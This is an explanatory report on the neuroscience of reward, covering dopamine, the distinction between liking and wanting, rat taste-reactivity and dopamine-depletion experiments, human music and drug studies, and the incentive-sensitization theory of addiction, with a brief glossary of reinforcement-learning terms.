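# Wanting, liking and the brain's reward signal, and what it means to seek reward

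## What the word "reward" refers to

In psychology and neuroscience, "reward" refers both to the things that animals and people approach and work for, such as food, sex, warmth or money, and to the brain processes those things set off. Research on these processes has centred on dopamine, a chemical that certain nerve cells release to influence others. In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), the University of Michigan psychologists Robinson and Berridge recall that they believed this too, until their own experiments on rats changed their minds. Many researchers now divide reward into parts. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) divides it into liking, wanting and learning. Computer scientists use the same word for a number that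 guides the training of a program.

A woman walking home from work passes a pizzeria. She had planned to cook, but the lit sign and the smell from the door catch her attention. She feels drawn to the place, goes in and orders a slice. The pizza is better than she expected. The following week she takes the same street home and stops again.

The word "reward" can refer to five different things in this episode. The first is the object itself, the pizza. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz uses the word this way in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (2015). Because no sense organ detects reward as the eye detects light, he defines rewards by their effects on behaviour: they induce learning, approach, choices and emotions. The second is the pleasure of eating the slice. The third is the tug she felt before any food reached her mouth, which the sign and the smell were enough to produce.

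Theories of learning add two less familiar meanings. The first is a quantity, r, that represents how good the outcome was on a single scale. It is distinct from the slice itself, since the same slice might yield a large r for someone hungry and a small, perhaps even negative, r for someone who had just eaten three. The second is the reward prediction error, the difference between how good the outcome was and how good she expected it to be. The pizza was better than she expected, and according to an influential theory, this difference changed what she did the following week. If she had expected a slice that good, she could have enjoyed it just as much without learning anything from it.

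The rest of this report covers which of these the brain's dopamine signal is, and what it could then mean for a brain or an artificial network to seek reward.

The five usually occur together, so observing brain activity alone doesn't show which one it reflects. A nerve cell that fires as she bites into the slice could be responding to the taste, the pleasure, the urge to take another bite or the surprise, and activity related to reward appears in nearly every part of the brain. To separate the five, researchers have to create situations in which one changes while the others stay the same.

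In a 1998 conference discussion, Salamone, in *Perspectives on Behavioural Function of Dopamine in the Nucleus Accumbens*, called "reward" "probably the most misused term in neuroscience", because some colleagues used it to mean pleasure, some motivation and others learning. Many people who study behaviour use it as a synonym for reinforcement, which is any event that makes an action more frequent by following it. That definition does not require pleasure, but a reader who confuses the two meanings will assume that whatever strengthens a habit must have felt good, which could easily be false. Berridge and colleagues point to evidence that rewards can influence behaviour in people who are not aware of them.

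### The dopamine system

Most of the brain's dopamine neurons have their cell bodies in two neighbouring clusters in the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Each cell sends out a fibre, its axon, which branches to make roughly 500,000 contacts with other cells. At these contacts, dopamine excites or inhibits the receiving cell. It also changes how that cell responds to its other inputs, and whether the connections carrying those inputs grow stronger or weaker.

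Wiring like this looks suited to broadcasting one message to many places at once, but "the dopamine signal" is probably several signals. In their review, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) stress that dopamine neurons with different targets have different genetic profiles and patterns of activity. A good deal of theory assumes a single message, which is only roughly right.

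The densest projections run to the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain that receives input from nearly all of the cerebral cortex. Its upper (dorsal) part is mostly involved in selecting actions. Its lower (ventral) part, which includes the nucleus accumbens, is more involved in rewards and in the feeling or significance attached to sensations. Fibres from the cortex end on the tips of tiny spines that cover the striatum's main cells, while dopamine fibres make contact at the stems of the same spines. Dopamine therefore arrives right beside the connections between cortex and striatum, and the evidence increasingly indicates that those connections change only when it arrives at the right moment. This makes dopamine a plausible learning signal, meaning one that changes connections and so changes later behaviour.

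The mesolimbic pathway, which will come up repeatedly, runs from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens. Dudhabhate and Costa say that activity resembling a prediction error is most evident there. The pathway is also a central part of the system that Berridge and Robinson, in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016), consider responsible for the motivational pull of rewards. So people who argue over whether dopamine is a learning signal or a source of motivation are largely arguing about the same cells.

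The accumbens sends its output mainly to the ventral pallidum, a region at the base of the forebrain, just in front of the hypothalamus. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* describes it as the channel through which most of this circuitry must act. Food, sex, cocaine and money all activate it in people. It also contains one of the few small sites where researchers can strengthen an animal's pleasure reactions.

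Dopamine neurons also work on more than one timescale. When little is happening, they fire at a slow, irregular background rate. At times they fire in bursts, which last one or two hundred milliseconds according to a later review by Schultz, *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019). Firing can also drop briefly below the background rate. Neuroscientists call the bursts and dips "phasic" and the background level "tonic".

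The distinction affects how to interpret many experiments. An electrode beside a single cell is good at picking up bursts. A drug that blocks dopamine's receptors, or a toxin that kills the cells, removes the effects of both the bursts and the background. If an animal stops looking for food after such a treatment, the result alone doesn't show which loss was responsible. Some of the apparent conflict between theories of dopamine may come from comparing these different kinds of evidence.

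### Pavlovian and instrumental learning

Pavlovian (or classical) learning is learning that one event predicts another. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov measured the saliva of dogs, which at first flowed when they received food but not when they heard a metronome. After he had repeatedly sounded the metronome shortly before giving food, a dog salivated at the sound too. The food came whatever the dog did, so no response was right or wrong. A sight or sound that has come to predict a reward in this way, such as the pizzeria's sign, is a cue. A cue can also turn another sight or sound into a cue. Pavlov's assistant showed a dog a black square and then sounded the metronome, without giving any food, and within ten trials the dog was salivating at the square. Money works in a similar way, since we value it for what having it predicts.

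In instrumental (or operant) learning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike watched cats escape from puzzle boxes by trial and error, and from this he drew the law of effect: actions that lead to pleasant outcomes become more likely, and actions that lead to unpleasant ones become less likely. The law combines two of the senses of reward, the pleasantness of an outcome and its power to strengthen behaviour. B. F. Skinner and other behaviourists later kept only the second, with good reason, because an observer can count lever presses but not pleasures. A rat will learn to press a lever for sugar water or for a pulse of current into its own brain, but an observer can't tell from the pressing alone whether the current is pleasant.

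Real behaviour nearly always mixes the two. The sign predicts pizza regardless of what the woman does, but she gets none unless she walks in and pays. Some learning also happens without a reward. Dudhabhate and Costa describe work from the 1930s onwards in which animals learned associations between neutral events, or learned while exploring freely, and later used what they had learned. So evidence that dopamine matters for learning would not by itself show that it is involved in reward in particular.

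### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how a program can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much numerical reward as possible. It took its first ideas from research on animal learning. In the 1990s, neuroscientists borrowed from it in turn when they noticed that recordings from dopamine neurons closely resembled a quantity in one of its algorithms.

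Its basic parts are easy to state, and the pizza will do for illustration.

- The **state** is the situation as the learner has access to it: this street, this time of evening, this degree of hunger.
- An **action** is something the learner can do in that state, such as going in or walking on.
- The **policy** is the rule that turns states into actions. It can be as simple as a table with one entry per situation, or it can involve a long computation.
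- **Primary reward**, or r, is the number that the learner receives when a good or bad outcome arrives.
- **Value**, or V, is the learned estimate of the total future reward to be expected from a state, usually with distant rewards counting for less than near ones.

Some learners also have a model of their surroundings, which lets them predict where an action would lead before trying it, but many learn without one.

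The distinction newcomers most often miss is between r and V. Standing at the door of the pizzeria brings no primary reward (it is cold, and there is nothing to eat), but the state has a high value because of what usually comes next. Sensible choices depend on value, because a learner that considered only immediate reward would never cross the street for dinner. V is a forecast of primary reward, so it can be wrong. If the pizzeria has changed hands and the new cook is terrible, the woman's estimate stays high until she eats there or hears about it. Primary reward can't be wrong in this way, because it determines what counts as a good outcome rather than estimating anything.

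Neither of them has to be the learning signal. In some algorithms, r itself determines how far the policy shifts after each attempt. In many others, the learning signal is the difference between what happened and what the algorithm had predicted.

When the learner is a program, a programmer writes the rule that sets r, for example one point for winning a game of backgammon and zero otherwise. An animal receives no such number, but evolution has built nervous systems that treat nourishing food, sex or an escape from danger as good without having to learn it. A theorist who writes r in a model of the brain assumes that something in the brain plays the corresponding role. That is unlikely to be a single master signal, so r is better read as shorthand for the combined effect of many systems that assess how good or bad things are.

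The learner's goal is usually described as getting as much reward as possible. This is a fair description of the problem the programmer set, but it may not describe anything the learner aims at. A policy can be a table of situations and actions that was shaped by many rewards but has no entry representing reward.

### Liking, wanting and desire

Researchers in this field often write "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks. Berridge and Robinson put them around "wanting" to show that they mean one particular form of motivation, which they named incentive salience. This is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and action, and it tends to come in pulses set off by cues or vivid imagery. Wanting in the ordinary sense is a thought-out preference that the person could state. The two usually go together, with the pull making the preference more urgent, but they can also conflict.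 A recovering addict may sincerely prefer never to take the drug again and still, on encountering its cues, feel drawn to it strongly enough to relapse.

The quotation marks around "liking" have a similar purpose. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015), a review of research on the loss of pleasure, uses the word with the marks to mean a core reaction to a reward that may be unconscious, and without them to mean pleasure that a person is aware of. To support the idea of an unconscious pleasure reaction, Berridge and colleagues can cite studies in which a happy face, flashed too briefly for people to notice, or a very low dose of cocaine produced measurable reactions but no conscious feeling of pleasure. Someone who thinks that pleasure is conscious by definition can accept those findings and still decline to call the reaction pleasure.

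From here on, wanting and liking appear without quotation marks and always have their technical meanings. Liking is the immediate hedonic reaction to a reward, measurable in the face, body or brain, whether or not it is conscious. Felt pleasure is the conscious enjoyment that people can report. Wanting is incentive salience, and desire is what people ordinarily mean by wanting something. The woman outside the pizzeria had a desire to go home and cook, but the sign triggered wanting.

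In most studies of people, participants rate how much they enjoy or want something. These ratings are direct evidence about felt pleasure and desire, but only indirect evidence about liking and wanting. Rats can't give ratings, so experimenters observe their facial and body movements, which are direct evidence about liking and wanting but only indirect evidence about what the rats feel.

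## Liking: pleasure as a measurable reaction

### Dopamine as the pleasure chemical

The neuroscientist Roy Wise and his colleagues developed the best-known version of the theory that dopamine produces pleasure, the anhedonia hypothesis (anhedonia means a loss of pleasure). Wise extended the theory to cues for rewards, which he thought come to produce pleasure through learning. If he was right, a rat on a drug that blocks dopamine receptors should still be able to eat but get little or no pleasure from it.

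Rats behave roughly as this predicts. On a moderate dose of such a drug, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food may start pressing at its usual rate and then gradually give up, much as an undrugged rat does when the food stops coming. That makes sense if the rat has to taste the food to discover that it is no longer any good. Killing the dopamine neurons with a large dose of the toxin 6-hydroxydopamine has a more drastic effect. The rats ignore food in front of them and will starve unless someone feeds them through a tube, although they can still walk, chew and swallow.

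Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, accepted these findings but not Wise's explanation. Lever presses, choices and the amount eaten all measure how strongly an animal pursues a reward. They measure pleasure only if animals pursue things exactly as much as they enjoy them, which was the assumption in dispute. Researchers still make the same inference. *Pro-dopaminergic pharmacological interventions for anhedonia in depression* (2025) mentions mice that preferred sugar water more strongly after receiving dopamine-raising drugs, and treats this as greater sensitivity to the reward. The mice may have wanted the sugar water more without enjoying it more.

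Wise later withdrew his claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure, but the idea persisted. Robinson and Berridge quote addiction researchers who wrote in 2016 that weaker dopamine signalling dulls pleasure.

### The taste reactivity test

Testing the hypothesis properly required a measure of pleasure that did not depend on the animal pursuing anything, and facial expressions provide one. On the first day of life, an infant who tastes something sweet relaxes its face and licks its lips, while a bitter taste produces an expression of disgust. Newborns have had no time to learn to fake or suppress these expressions, as adults can. Apes and monkeys make similar faces, though the resemblance to ours is weaker in more distantly related species. Rats share some of the movements, sticking out their tongues rhythmically at sugar and gaping at bitter quinine. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in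 *Pleasure systems in the brain*, regard the expressions as homologous, meaning inherited from a common ancestor.

In the taste reactivity test, an experimenter counts the movements a rat makes in response to a taste. A tube implanted in the rat's cheek delivers a millilitre of solution over one minute, so the rat doesn't have to approach, choose or lap. A camera films its mouth using a mirror under the transparent floor, and a scorer reviews the recording in slow motion, sometimes frame by frame. Tongue protrusions (rhythmic or sideways) and paw licks count as hedonic reactions, or liking. Gapes, headshakes, chin rubs, face washing and flailing forelimbs count as aversive. Some movements, such as letting the solution drip out, count as neither because they are less reliable signs of how the rat evaluates the taste.

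The main evidence that these movements show how much a rat likes a taste is that they change in the same direction as people's ratings of pleasantness. Hunger makes sweet things more pleasant to people and increases rats' hedonic reactions to them. A lack of sodium does the same for salt in both species. People who fall ill after eating something often find it unpleasant from then on, and rats start to gape at a sweet taste if they fell ill after an earlier exposure to it.

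### Rats without dopamine

In an earlier experiment, the same laboratory had found normal taste reactions in rats that had lost an average of 85 percent of the dopamine in the dorsal striatum and no longer ate. This result was not decisive because the remaining dopamine might have been enough for normal reactions, especially since nobody had measured how much was left in the nucleus accumbens. The 1998 experiments were meant to address these problems.

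Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with 6-hydroxydopamine at a point where the fibres from both clusters of dopamine neurons run close together. Ten control rats received an injection without the toxin. Two of the 28 died, and four began eating again within a week. The experimenters excluded those four to test whether liking could persist without wanting. Twelve of the others refused all food throughout the first series of tests, which ended 17 days after surgery, and were kept alive with liquid meals through a stomach tube.

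These twelve animals had lost an average of 90 percent of their dopamine in the dorsal striatum and 74 percent in the accumbens. Eight of them had lost more than 98 percent in the dorsal striatum, but their average loss in the accumbens was 85 percent. Only three had lost more than 99 percent in both regions. The often-repeated figure of 98 to 99 percent is therefore true of eight animals for the dorsal striatum, but of only three for the accumbens, the region more closely associated with reward.

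The first experiment tested reactions to sugar and quinine. The twelve rats made as many hedonic reactions to sugar as the controls did, and both groups made more to a strong solution than to a weak one. The eight rats with heavier losses made more than the controls, averaging 5.9 against 3.3. The three most depleted rats did not show this increase. They made slightly more aversive reactions than the controls to the weak sugar solution, but none to the strong one. Every group reacted normally to quinine.

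In the second experiment, eight dopamine-depleted rats and seven controls tasted a sweet mixture that was new to them. After each of the first three tastings, the experimenters injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. By the fourth tasting, the rats made fewer hedonic reactions and many more aversive ones, and these changes were about as large in the depleted rats as in the controls. One of the three most depleted rats made as many hedonic reactions as before, but all three made many more aversive ones. So the rats could learn a new dislike with very little dopamine. It remained an open question whether they could also have learned to like something new.

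The third experiment tested whether a drug could increase liking in dopamine-depleted rats. Diazepam, the sedative sold as Valium, does not act mainly through dopamine, and it makes normal rats react more positively to sugar. It had the same effect in seven depleted rats. In the three that had lost the most dopamine, the average rose from about 4.7 hedonic reactions to 14.3, but with so few animals the change was not statistically significant.

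Together these results are strong evidence that rats do not need normal levels of dopamine to like sugar. They are weaker evidence that dopamine contributes nothing to liking, since groups this small could easily miss a modest reduction. Berridge and Robinson themselves allowed that dopamine might normally contribute to pleasure, as one part of a system with some redundancy.

The rats' brains may also have adjusted in the week or more between surgery and testing. Drugs that block dopamine receptors largely avoid this problem because they act too quickly for the brain to adjust much. In an early study, haloperidol did not reduce rats' hedonic reactions to sugar or increase their aversive reactions to quinine. Two later studies from another laboratory seemed to show the opposite with a different drug, pimozide, which reduced hedonic reactions to sugar when the infusion lasted ten minutes and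 appeared to increase aversive reactions to quinine.

A later collaborative study found more mundane explanations. Pimozide left reactions in the first minute mostly unchanged, but over longer infusions it reduced hedonic and aversive reactions alike. A loss of pleasure should have reduced only the hedonic ones, so it seems the rats found it increasingly hard to keep up any vigorous movement. Disgust appeared to increase because rats on pimozide moved around less, so they spent more time in the camera's view and the scorers saw more of their gapes.

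### Hedonic hotspots

Liking depends on other chemicals and on some small areas of the brain. Researchers located these areas by injecting tiny amounts of various drugs into rats' brains and counting the rats' liking reactions to sugar. In one part of the accumbens, drugs that stimulate opioid receptors (the receptors on which morphine acts) can at least double these reactions. This site measures about one cubic millimetre, roughly a tenth of the accumbens. Anandamide, one of the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals, or endocannabinoids, has a similar effect in an overlapping area. Berridge and Kringelbach call such sites hedonic hotspots. In a coldspot further back in the accumbens, the same opioid drugs cut liking reactions to about half their normal level.

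Stimulating dopamine in the hotspot increased rats' motivation to eat as effectively as opioids did, but it didn't change their reactions to sugar. In the coldspot, stimulating one type of opioid receptor increased the rats' motivation to eat but made them like sugar less. This second result is hard to explain if animals eat more because the food tastes better.

The ventral pallidum, the main target of the accumbens, has a hotspot of similar size at its rear. Opioids and orexin, another brain chemical, can each more than double liking when they act there. The two hotspots appear to work as a single circuit, since blocking opioid activity in either one prevents opioid stimulation of the other from increasing liking.

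Rats with a damaged nucleus accumbens still like sugar, but rats with damage to the rear of the ventral pallidum gape and shake their heads at it, as if it were bitter. Berridge and Kringelbach know of no other site where damage has such an effect on the pleasure of taste. It seems that normal liking needs the ventral pallidum but not the accumbens, even though the accumbens can increase liking.

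### Whether the reaction is only a reflex

A rat whose brainstem has been cut off from its forebrain still makes the basic reactions to tastes, and so do infants born without most of the brain above the brainstem. Berridge and Robinson accept that these rats and infants almost certainly feel no pleasure. Someone could therefore object that the test measures a reflex, and that the dopamine-depleted rats had kept the reflex but lost the pleasure.

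They answer that the forebrain controls which reaction a taste produces in an intact animal. Very salty water normally makes a rat gape, but a rat short of sodium licks at it, then gapes again once its sodium level recovers, which a fixed reflex would not do. The second depletion experiment also supports their answer. The depleted rats learned to dislike a taste that had been paired with illness. Rats with a disconnected forebrain can't change their reactions after such a pairing, so the forebrain must still have been influencing the depleted rats' reactions.

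Other critics have suggested that illness or hunger changes how food tastes, so that a rat gapes because something sweet now seems bitter. But people who have developed an aversion to a sweet food say that it tastes as sweet as ever and is now unpleasant. Wise doubted that the test shows much more than whether an animal swallows or rejects its food. But a rat that has eaten its fill will refuse more food without gaping at it, so refusing food doesn't always mean disliking it.

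All this is good evidence that the reactions express an evaluation of the taste, but it doesn't establish that the rat feels pleasure. Berridge and Robinson say that the test does not measure subjective experience. How much this gap matters depends partly on what one thinks felt pleasure requires. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, links human emotional feelings to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that is poorly developed in rats. He argues that responses such as freezing are a poor guide to emotion, because an animal can produce them without representing any goal. He isn't discussing gapes and licks, but a similar argument would apply to them if they were reflexes.

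Berridge and Kringelbach think structures beneath the cortex can also produce feelings of pleasure. They cite children born with almost no cortex who smile and giggle when a familiar adult plays with them. But giggling, like the rats' reactions, is only behaviour, so it doesn't establish that the children feel pleasure. A better example is a patient who had lost the orbitofrontal cortex and much of the surrounding tissue but could still describe having "a strong feeling of happiness". Rolls, however, cites evidence that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex impairs people's emotional feelings. Both positions may be right if the area contributes to such feelings but isn't necessary for all of them.

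### Ratings from people

People can say whether they enjoyed something, but experimenters cannot remove their dopamine. Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, is an imperfect substitute. In one study, patients rated sweet and salty tastes as no less pleasant than healthy people did, and rated the sweetest solutions as more pleasant. Robinson and Berridge describe later work in which patients gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about these and other rewards.

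Drug experiments mostly support the same conclusion. When Brauer and de Wit gave volunteers amphetamine with pimozide, pimozide did not change how much they said they liked the amphetamine, but its highest dose reduced how much they said they wanted it. A review by Brauer and colleagues found that dopamine blockers reduced amphetamine's euphoric effects in only two of ten studies, typically at doses high enough to be unpleasant on their own. Rolls, whose theory of emotion differs considerably from Berridge's, also accepts that lowering or blocking dopamine reduces people's reported wanting for food and drugs without reducing their reported liking. He considers this an exception, because a motivational state such as hunger normally makes food more pleasant.

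The separation between wanting and liking isn't complete. In one experiment, people addicted to crack cocaine watched a video of someone preparing the drug. Haloperidol reduced the craving this produced and, to a lesser extent, the "high" they reported from watching. Berridge and Robinson admit that this does not fit their theory well. They add that people interpret their own feelings when they rate them, so a rating may mix wanting with liking. That caution is reasonable, but it applies equally to the ratings that support their theory.

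Antidepressants that increase dopamine activity produce relatively small improvements in anhedonia, according to *Research agenda to advance anhedonia assessment, understanding and treatment* (2026), a report from a meeting of experts. If dopamine were the main source of pleasure, these drugs ought to do more for people with depression who have stopped enjoying things. This is only a rough test, because doctors use "anhedonia" to mean a loss of interest as well as a loss of pleasure.

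The people in these studies still had a good deal of working dopamine, unlike the most depleted rats. But for sweet tastes, which researchers have tested in both humans and animals, the findings agree.

### Music

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (Ferreri, Mas-Herrero, Zatorre and colleagues, 2019), a study of 27 healthy volunteers. Each volunteer took three treatments, one per session: levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine; risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors; and a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both the pleasure people took in music and their motivation to hear it, and risperidone reduced both. According to the Sant Pau Research Institute, participants were also willing to spend more on music after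 levodopa than after risperidone.

This is a serious result because each person served as their own comparison and the two drugs moved enjoyment in opposite directions. Risperidone also blocks serotonin receptors, so its effect alone would be hard to interpret, but that can't explain the effect of levodopa. The experiment shows that changing dopamine can change how much people enjoy music, though they might still enjoy it when dopamine is low. One of the researchers, Antoni Rodríguez Fornells, claimed more than the experiment establishes when he said in a statement from the University of Barcelona that enjoying music, wanting to hear it again and being willing to pay for it all depend on dopamine.

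Dopamine may do something different for abstract rewards, which would reconcile this with the work on taste. A summary of the study from ICREA, the Catalan research institution to which Rodríguez Fornells belongs, favours this reading and contrasts music with food, whose pleasure researchers have mainly linked to opioids. Another possibility is that expectation is a large part of what people enjoy in music. A listener waiting for a favourite chorus wants it and enjoys the song at the same time, so a drug that altered the wanting might well alter ratings of the enjoyment. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder*, a literature review, describes evidence that part of the dorsal striatum releases dopamine mainly while people anticipate the music, and the accumbens mainly while they listen to it.

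The appeal to expectation is plausible but a little too convenient. If every effect of dopamine on rated pleasure counts as wanting, no rating could count against the view that dopamine is not needed for pleasure. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* (2026), a brain-imaging study of fifteen people, provides some more direct evidence. A tracer that attaches to one type of dopamine receptor bound less during music than during silence, as expected if music released dopamine. Changes in binding did not correlate with changes in how pleasant people found the music. But a study of fifteen people could have missed a real relationship, so this result does little to offset the drug study.

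The evidence against the anhedonia hypothesis is strong for sweet tastes, but it is too early to extend that conclusion to every human pleasure. Testing the same volunteers with both music and milkshakes, on the same doses of levodopa and risperidone, could help show whether the disagreement comes from the kind of reward or from how researchers have studied it.

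## Wanting: the pull of rewards and their cues

The rats that had lost their dopamine still liked sugar, yet they would have starved with food in front of them. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine supplies the motivation to pursue a reward rather than the pleasure of getting it. If so, extra dopamine should make animals pursue rewards harder without making them like those rewards more.

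### What incentive salience is

The strength of incentive salience, the pull of a reward or its cue, depends on what the cue has come to predict and on the brain's current state, which hunger, stress and drugs can all alter. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) credits this rule to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. The rule explains why the smell of pizza is more enticing before dinner than after, even though the smell predicts the same thing both times.

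A desire, by contrast, depends on what a person remembers about an outcome and believes about how to achieve it. The pull of the pizzeria's sign didn't depend on such reasoning, and it might have faded once the woman was round the corner.

Wanting also differs from expecting a reward. Suppose a lever slides out of the wall shortly before food drops into a dish. Some rats run to the dish when the lever appears. Others, known as sign-trackers, go to the lever and may even nibble it, though touching it has no effect. Both groups have evidently learned that the lever predicts food, but only the sign-trackers are drawn to the lever, and only their response depends on dopamine. A cue can even attract rats more strongly when it predicts a reward less reliably, as when the reward follows it half the time instead of every time.

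Hunger seems to motivate eating mainly by making food and its cues more attractive. An older view, drive theory, explained motivation as an escape from an unpleasant state such as hunger, but Berridge reviews findings that are hard to reconcile with it. Rats don't eat more in a place where they have often been hungry, but a cue for food they once ate while hungry can make them eat when they are full. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese.

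### How researchers measure it

*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* lists three signs that a cue has incentive salience. The cue attracts the animal, the animal will work to obtain the cue alone, and the cue triggers pulses of motivation to get the reward. Sign-tracking is one measure of attraction, but approaching the food dish also counts as evidence, according to the same review. In people, researchers often measure attraction by tracking eye movements. Reward cues draw the eyes even when someone is deliberately looking for something else.

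Researchers usually measure the pulses with Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. A rat first learns to press a lever for sugar. In separate sessions, when it can't press, it learns that a light or sound predicts free sugar. In the test, the experimenter returns the lever and turns the cue on from time to time, but gives no sugar. Rats press more while the cue is on. No reward follows these presses, so reward can't be strengthening them during the test. The rat isn't working for the cue either, because pressing doesn't produce it.

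### Experiments that raise dopamine

Researchers at the University of Michigan used this test to find out what extra dopamine in the nucleus accumbens does. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. A second lever never produced anything, so an increase in pressing it would have been a sign of general arousal. Separately, they paired a 30-second light with free pellets fifty times. A control group received the light and the pellets at unrelated times. Before each test, the researchers injected the accumbens with either amphetamine, which releases dopamine, or a harmless solution.

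When the light came on, the rats pressed for sugar in bursts, and amphetamine increased these bursts. As Berridge describes the findings, it did not raise the rats' effort between cues or their response to a sound that had never predicted sugar. Dopamine stayed high throughout the session, but the extra effort faded within a minute or so after the cue disappeared. This is hard to explain as arousal, which should have lasted as long as the dopamine did, or as learning, since the rats had learned nothing new about how much sugar to expect.

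To test liking, the researchers gave the same doses of amphetamine to 11 other rats and then infused a bittersweet mixture of sugar and quinine into their mouths. The mixture normally produces both hedonic and aversive reactions, which left room for either to change. Amphetamine did not increase the hedonic reactions.

Amphetamine affects other brain chemicals too, so it helps to raise dopamine more selectively. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a tenth of the normal amount of the protein that clears away released dopamine. Their synaptic dopamine was 70 percent above normal. When these mice ran down a runway for a sweet reward, they left the start box sooner than ordinary mice, paused less, resisted distractions better and took a more direct route. But sugar produced no more liking reactions in them than in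 ordinary mice.

The mutant mice also needed fewer trials to learn the task, so their speed might have come from better learning rather than stronger wanting. *Dopamine scales performance in the absence of new learning* (2006) describes an experiment that avoided this problem by training mice before switching on a similar genetic change, which raised the steady firing of dopamine neurons without changing their bursts. When retested, the mice performed better at working for reward. Dopamine can therefore increase effort without new learning, although this result doesn't show that cues caused the increase.

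Researchers have also made rats pursue something painful. Rats that touch an electrified rod normally avoid it after one or two mild shocks. The researchers used light to activate neurons in the central amygdala, a region that can recruit the mesolimbic system, whenever rats came near the rod. These rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly despite the shocks, and climbed over a barrier to reach it. They also sought out cues associated with the shock. When the researchers paired the same stimulation with sugar, rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine. Pairing it with cocaine had the opposite effect.

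Robinson and Berridge say that the stimulation does not increase liking and that the shocks remain unpleasant, so the rats were not putting up with the shocks because the stimulation felt good. If they are right, an animal can want something it doesn't like at all. But the experimenters stimulated the amygdala rather than dopamine neurons, so the result is less direct evidence about dopamine than the amphetamine experiment.

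Most of the evidence from people also links dopamine more closely to wanting than to liking. Berridge cites studies in which levodopa did not make ordinary volunteers report more pleasure. In others, the amount of dopamine released by amphetamine or levodopa was closely related to how much people said they wanted more of the drug, but only weakly to how much they said they liked it. The music experiment, in which levodopa increased enjoyment, is an exception.

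### Wanting without awareness

In theory, incentive salience can affect people without their noticing it. In one experiment, thirsty volunteers were shown happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to perceive them consciously. Their mood ratings did not change, but those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those shown neutral faces, and were willing to pay more for it. Angry faces had the opposite effect, so the faces were not simply making people more alert. Volunteers who weren't thirsty showed neither effect, as the Bindra-Toates rule predicts.

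In a more striking case, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion into a vein. One day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too low to produce noticeable feelings or a detectable change in the heart or circulation. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, but did not work for an actual placebo.

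Robinson and Berridge interpret both results as wanting without conscious desire or pleasure. The results show that people can choose a drug without knowing that they prefer it, but not that the button exerted any pull. The drug might have strengthened whatever action came before it, as the law of effect describes, and left the users with a habit of pressing on that side. The morphine researchers wrote of "reinforcing effects", which fits this reading at least as well. The experiment with the drink is better evidence for wanting, because the faces changed how people responded to a reward they had not yet tasted.

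### Incentive-sensitization theory

Robinson and Berridge proposed their theory of addiction in 1993, partly because pleasure and withdrawal left much unexplained. Nicotine gives little pleasure, cocaine causes only mild withdrawal, and people often relapse months or years after withdrawal ends. The theory combines three premises.

The first is that repeated, intermittent use of an addictive drug sensitizes the mesolimbic system in vulnerable people. A sensitized system overreacts to the drug and its cues but is not overactive all the time. The pattern of use matters as well as the amount. Rats that can take cocaine only in short bouts separated by pauses take less of it than rats with continuous access for six hours or more, but they develop stronger sensitization and more motivation for the drug. Genes, sex, hormones and past stress affect who is vulnerable, which may help explain why only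 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted.

The second premise is that sensitization persists. Researchers have found it in rats and people years after the last dose, while withdrawal usually fades within days or weeks. The third premise is that dopamine produces wanting but not liking.

If all three are true, vulnerable people who keep taking a drug should feel an increasingly strong pull from its cues, whatever happens to their enjoyment. They take the drug around particular sights, places and equipment, so these come to trigger the wanting, which becomes focused on the drug. The theory does not require enjoyment to fall. Robinson and Berridge accept some blame for the misunderstanding that it does, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed enjoyment falling. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time,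 while their liking for it "remained high and stable". These were the drinkers' own ratings, so they are only indirect evidence about incentive salience.

Sensitization is harder to demonstrate in people than in rats, and studies of dopamine release in addicted people have produced conflicting results. Robinson and Berridge argue that being in a laboratory can suppress a sensitized response because people have learned that drugs are not available there. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, tend not to crave a cigarette until a long flight is nearly over. Cocaine users have shown sensitized dopamine responses when researchers let them prepare the drug with their usual equipment, but not when the equipment was missing. This explanation has some support, but it makes it hard to count a brain scan that shows no sensitization as evidence against the theory.

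### Parkinson's patients on dopamine drugs

People with untreated Parkinson's disease are less likely than others to abuse drugs or develop compulsive behaviours. But when they take drugs that directly stimulate certain dopamine receptors, some begin to gamble, shop, binge on food or pursue sex compulsively. In 2018 Berridge put the proportion affected at 15 percent or more, and Robinson and Berridge later cited figures of up to 45 percent for strong new urges. The compulsions typically decline when doctors reduce or stop the medication.

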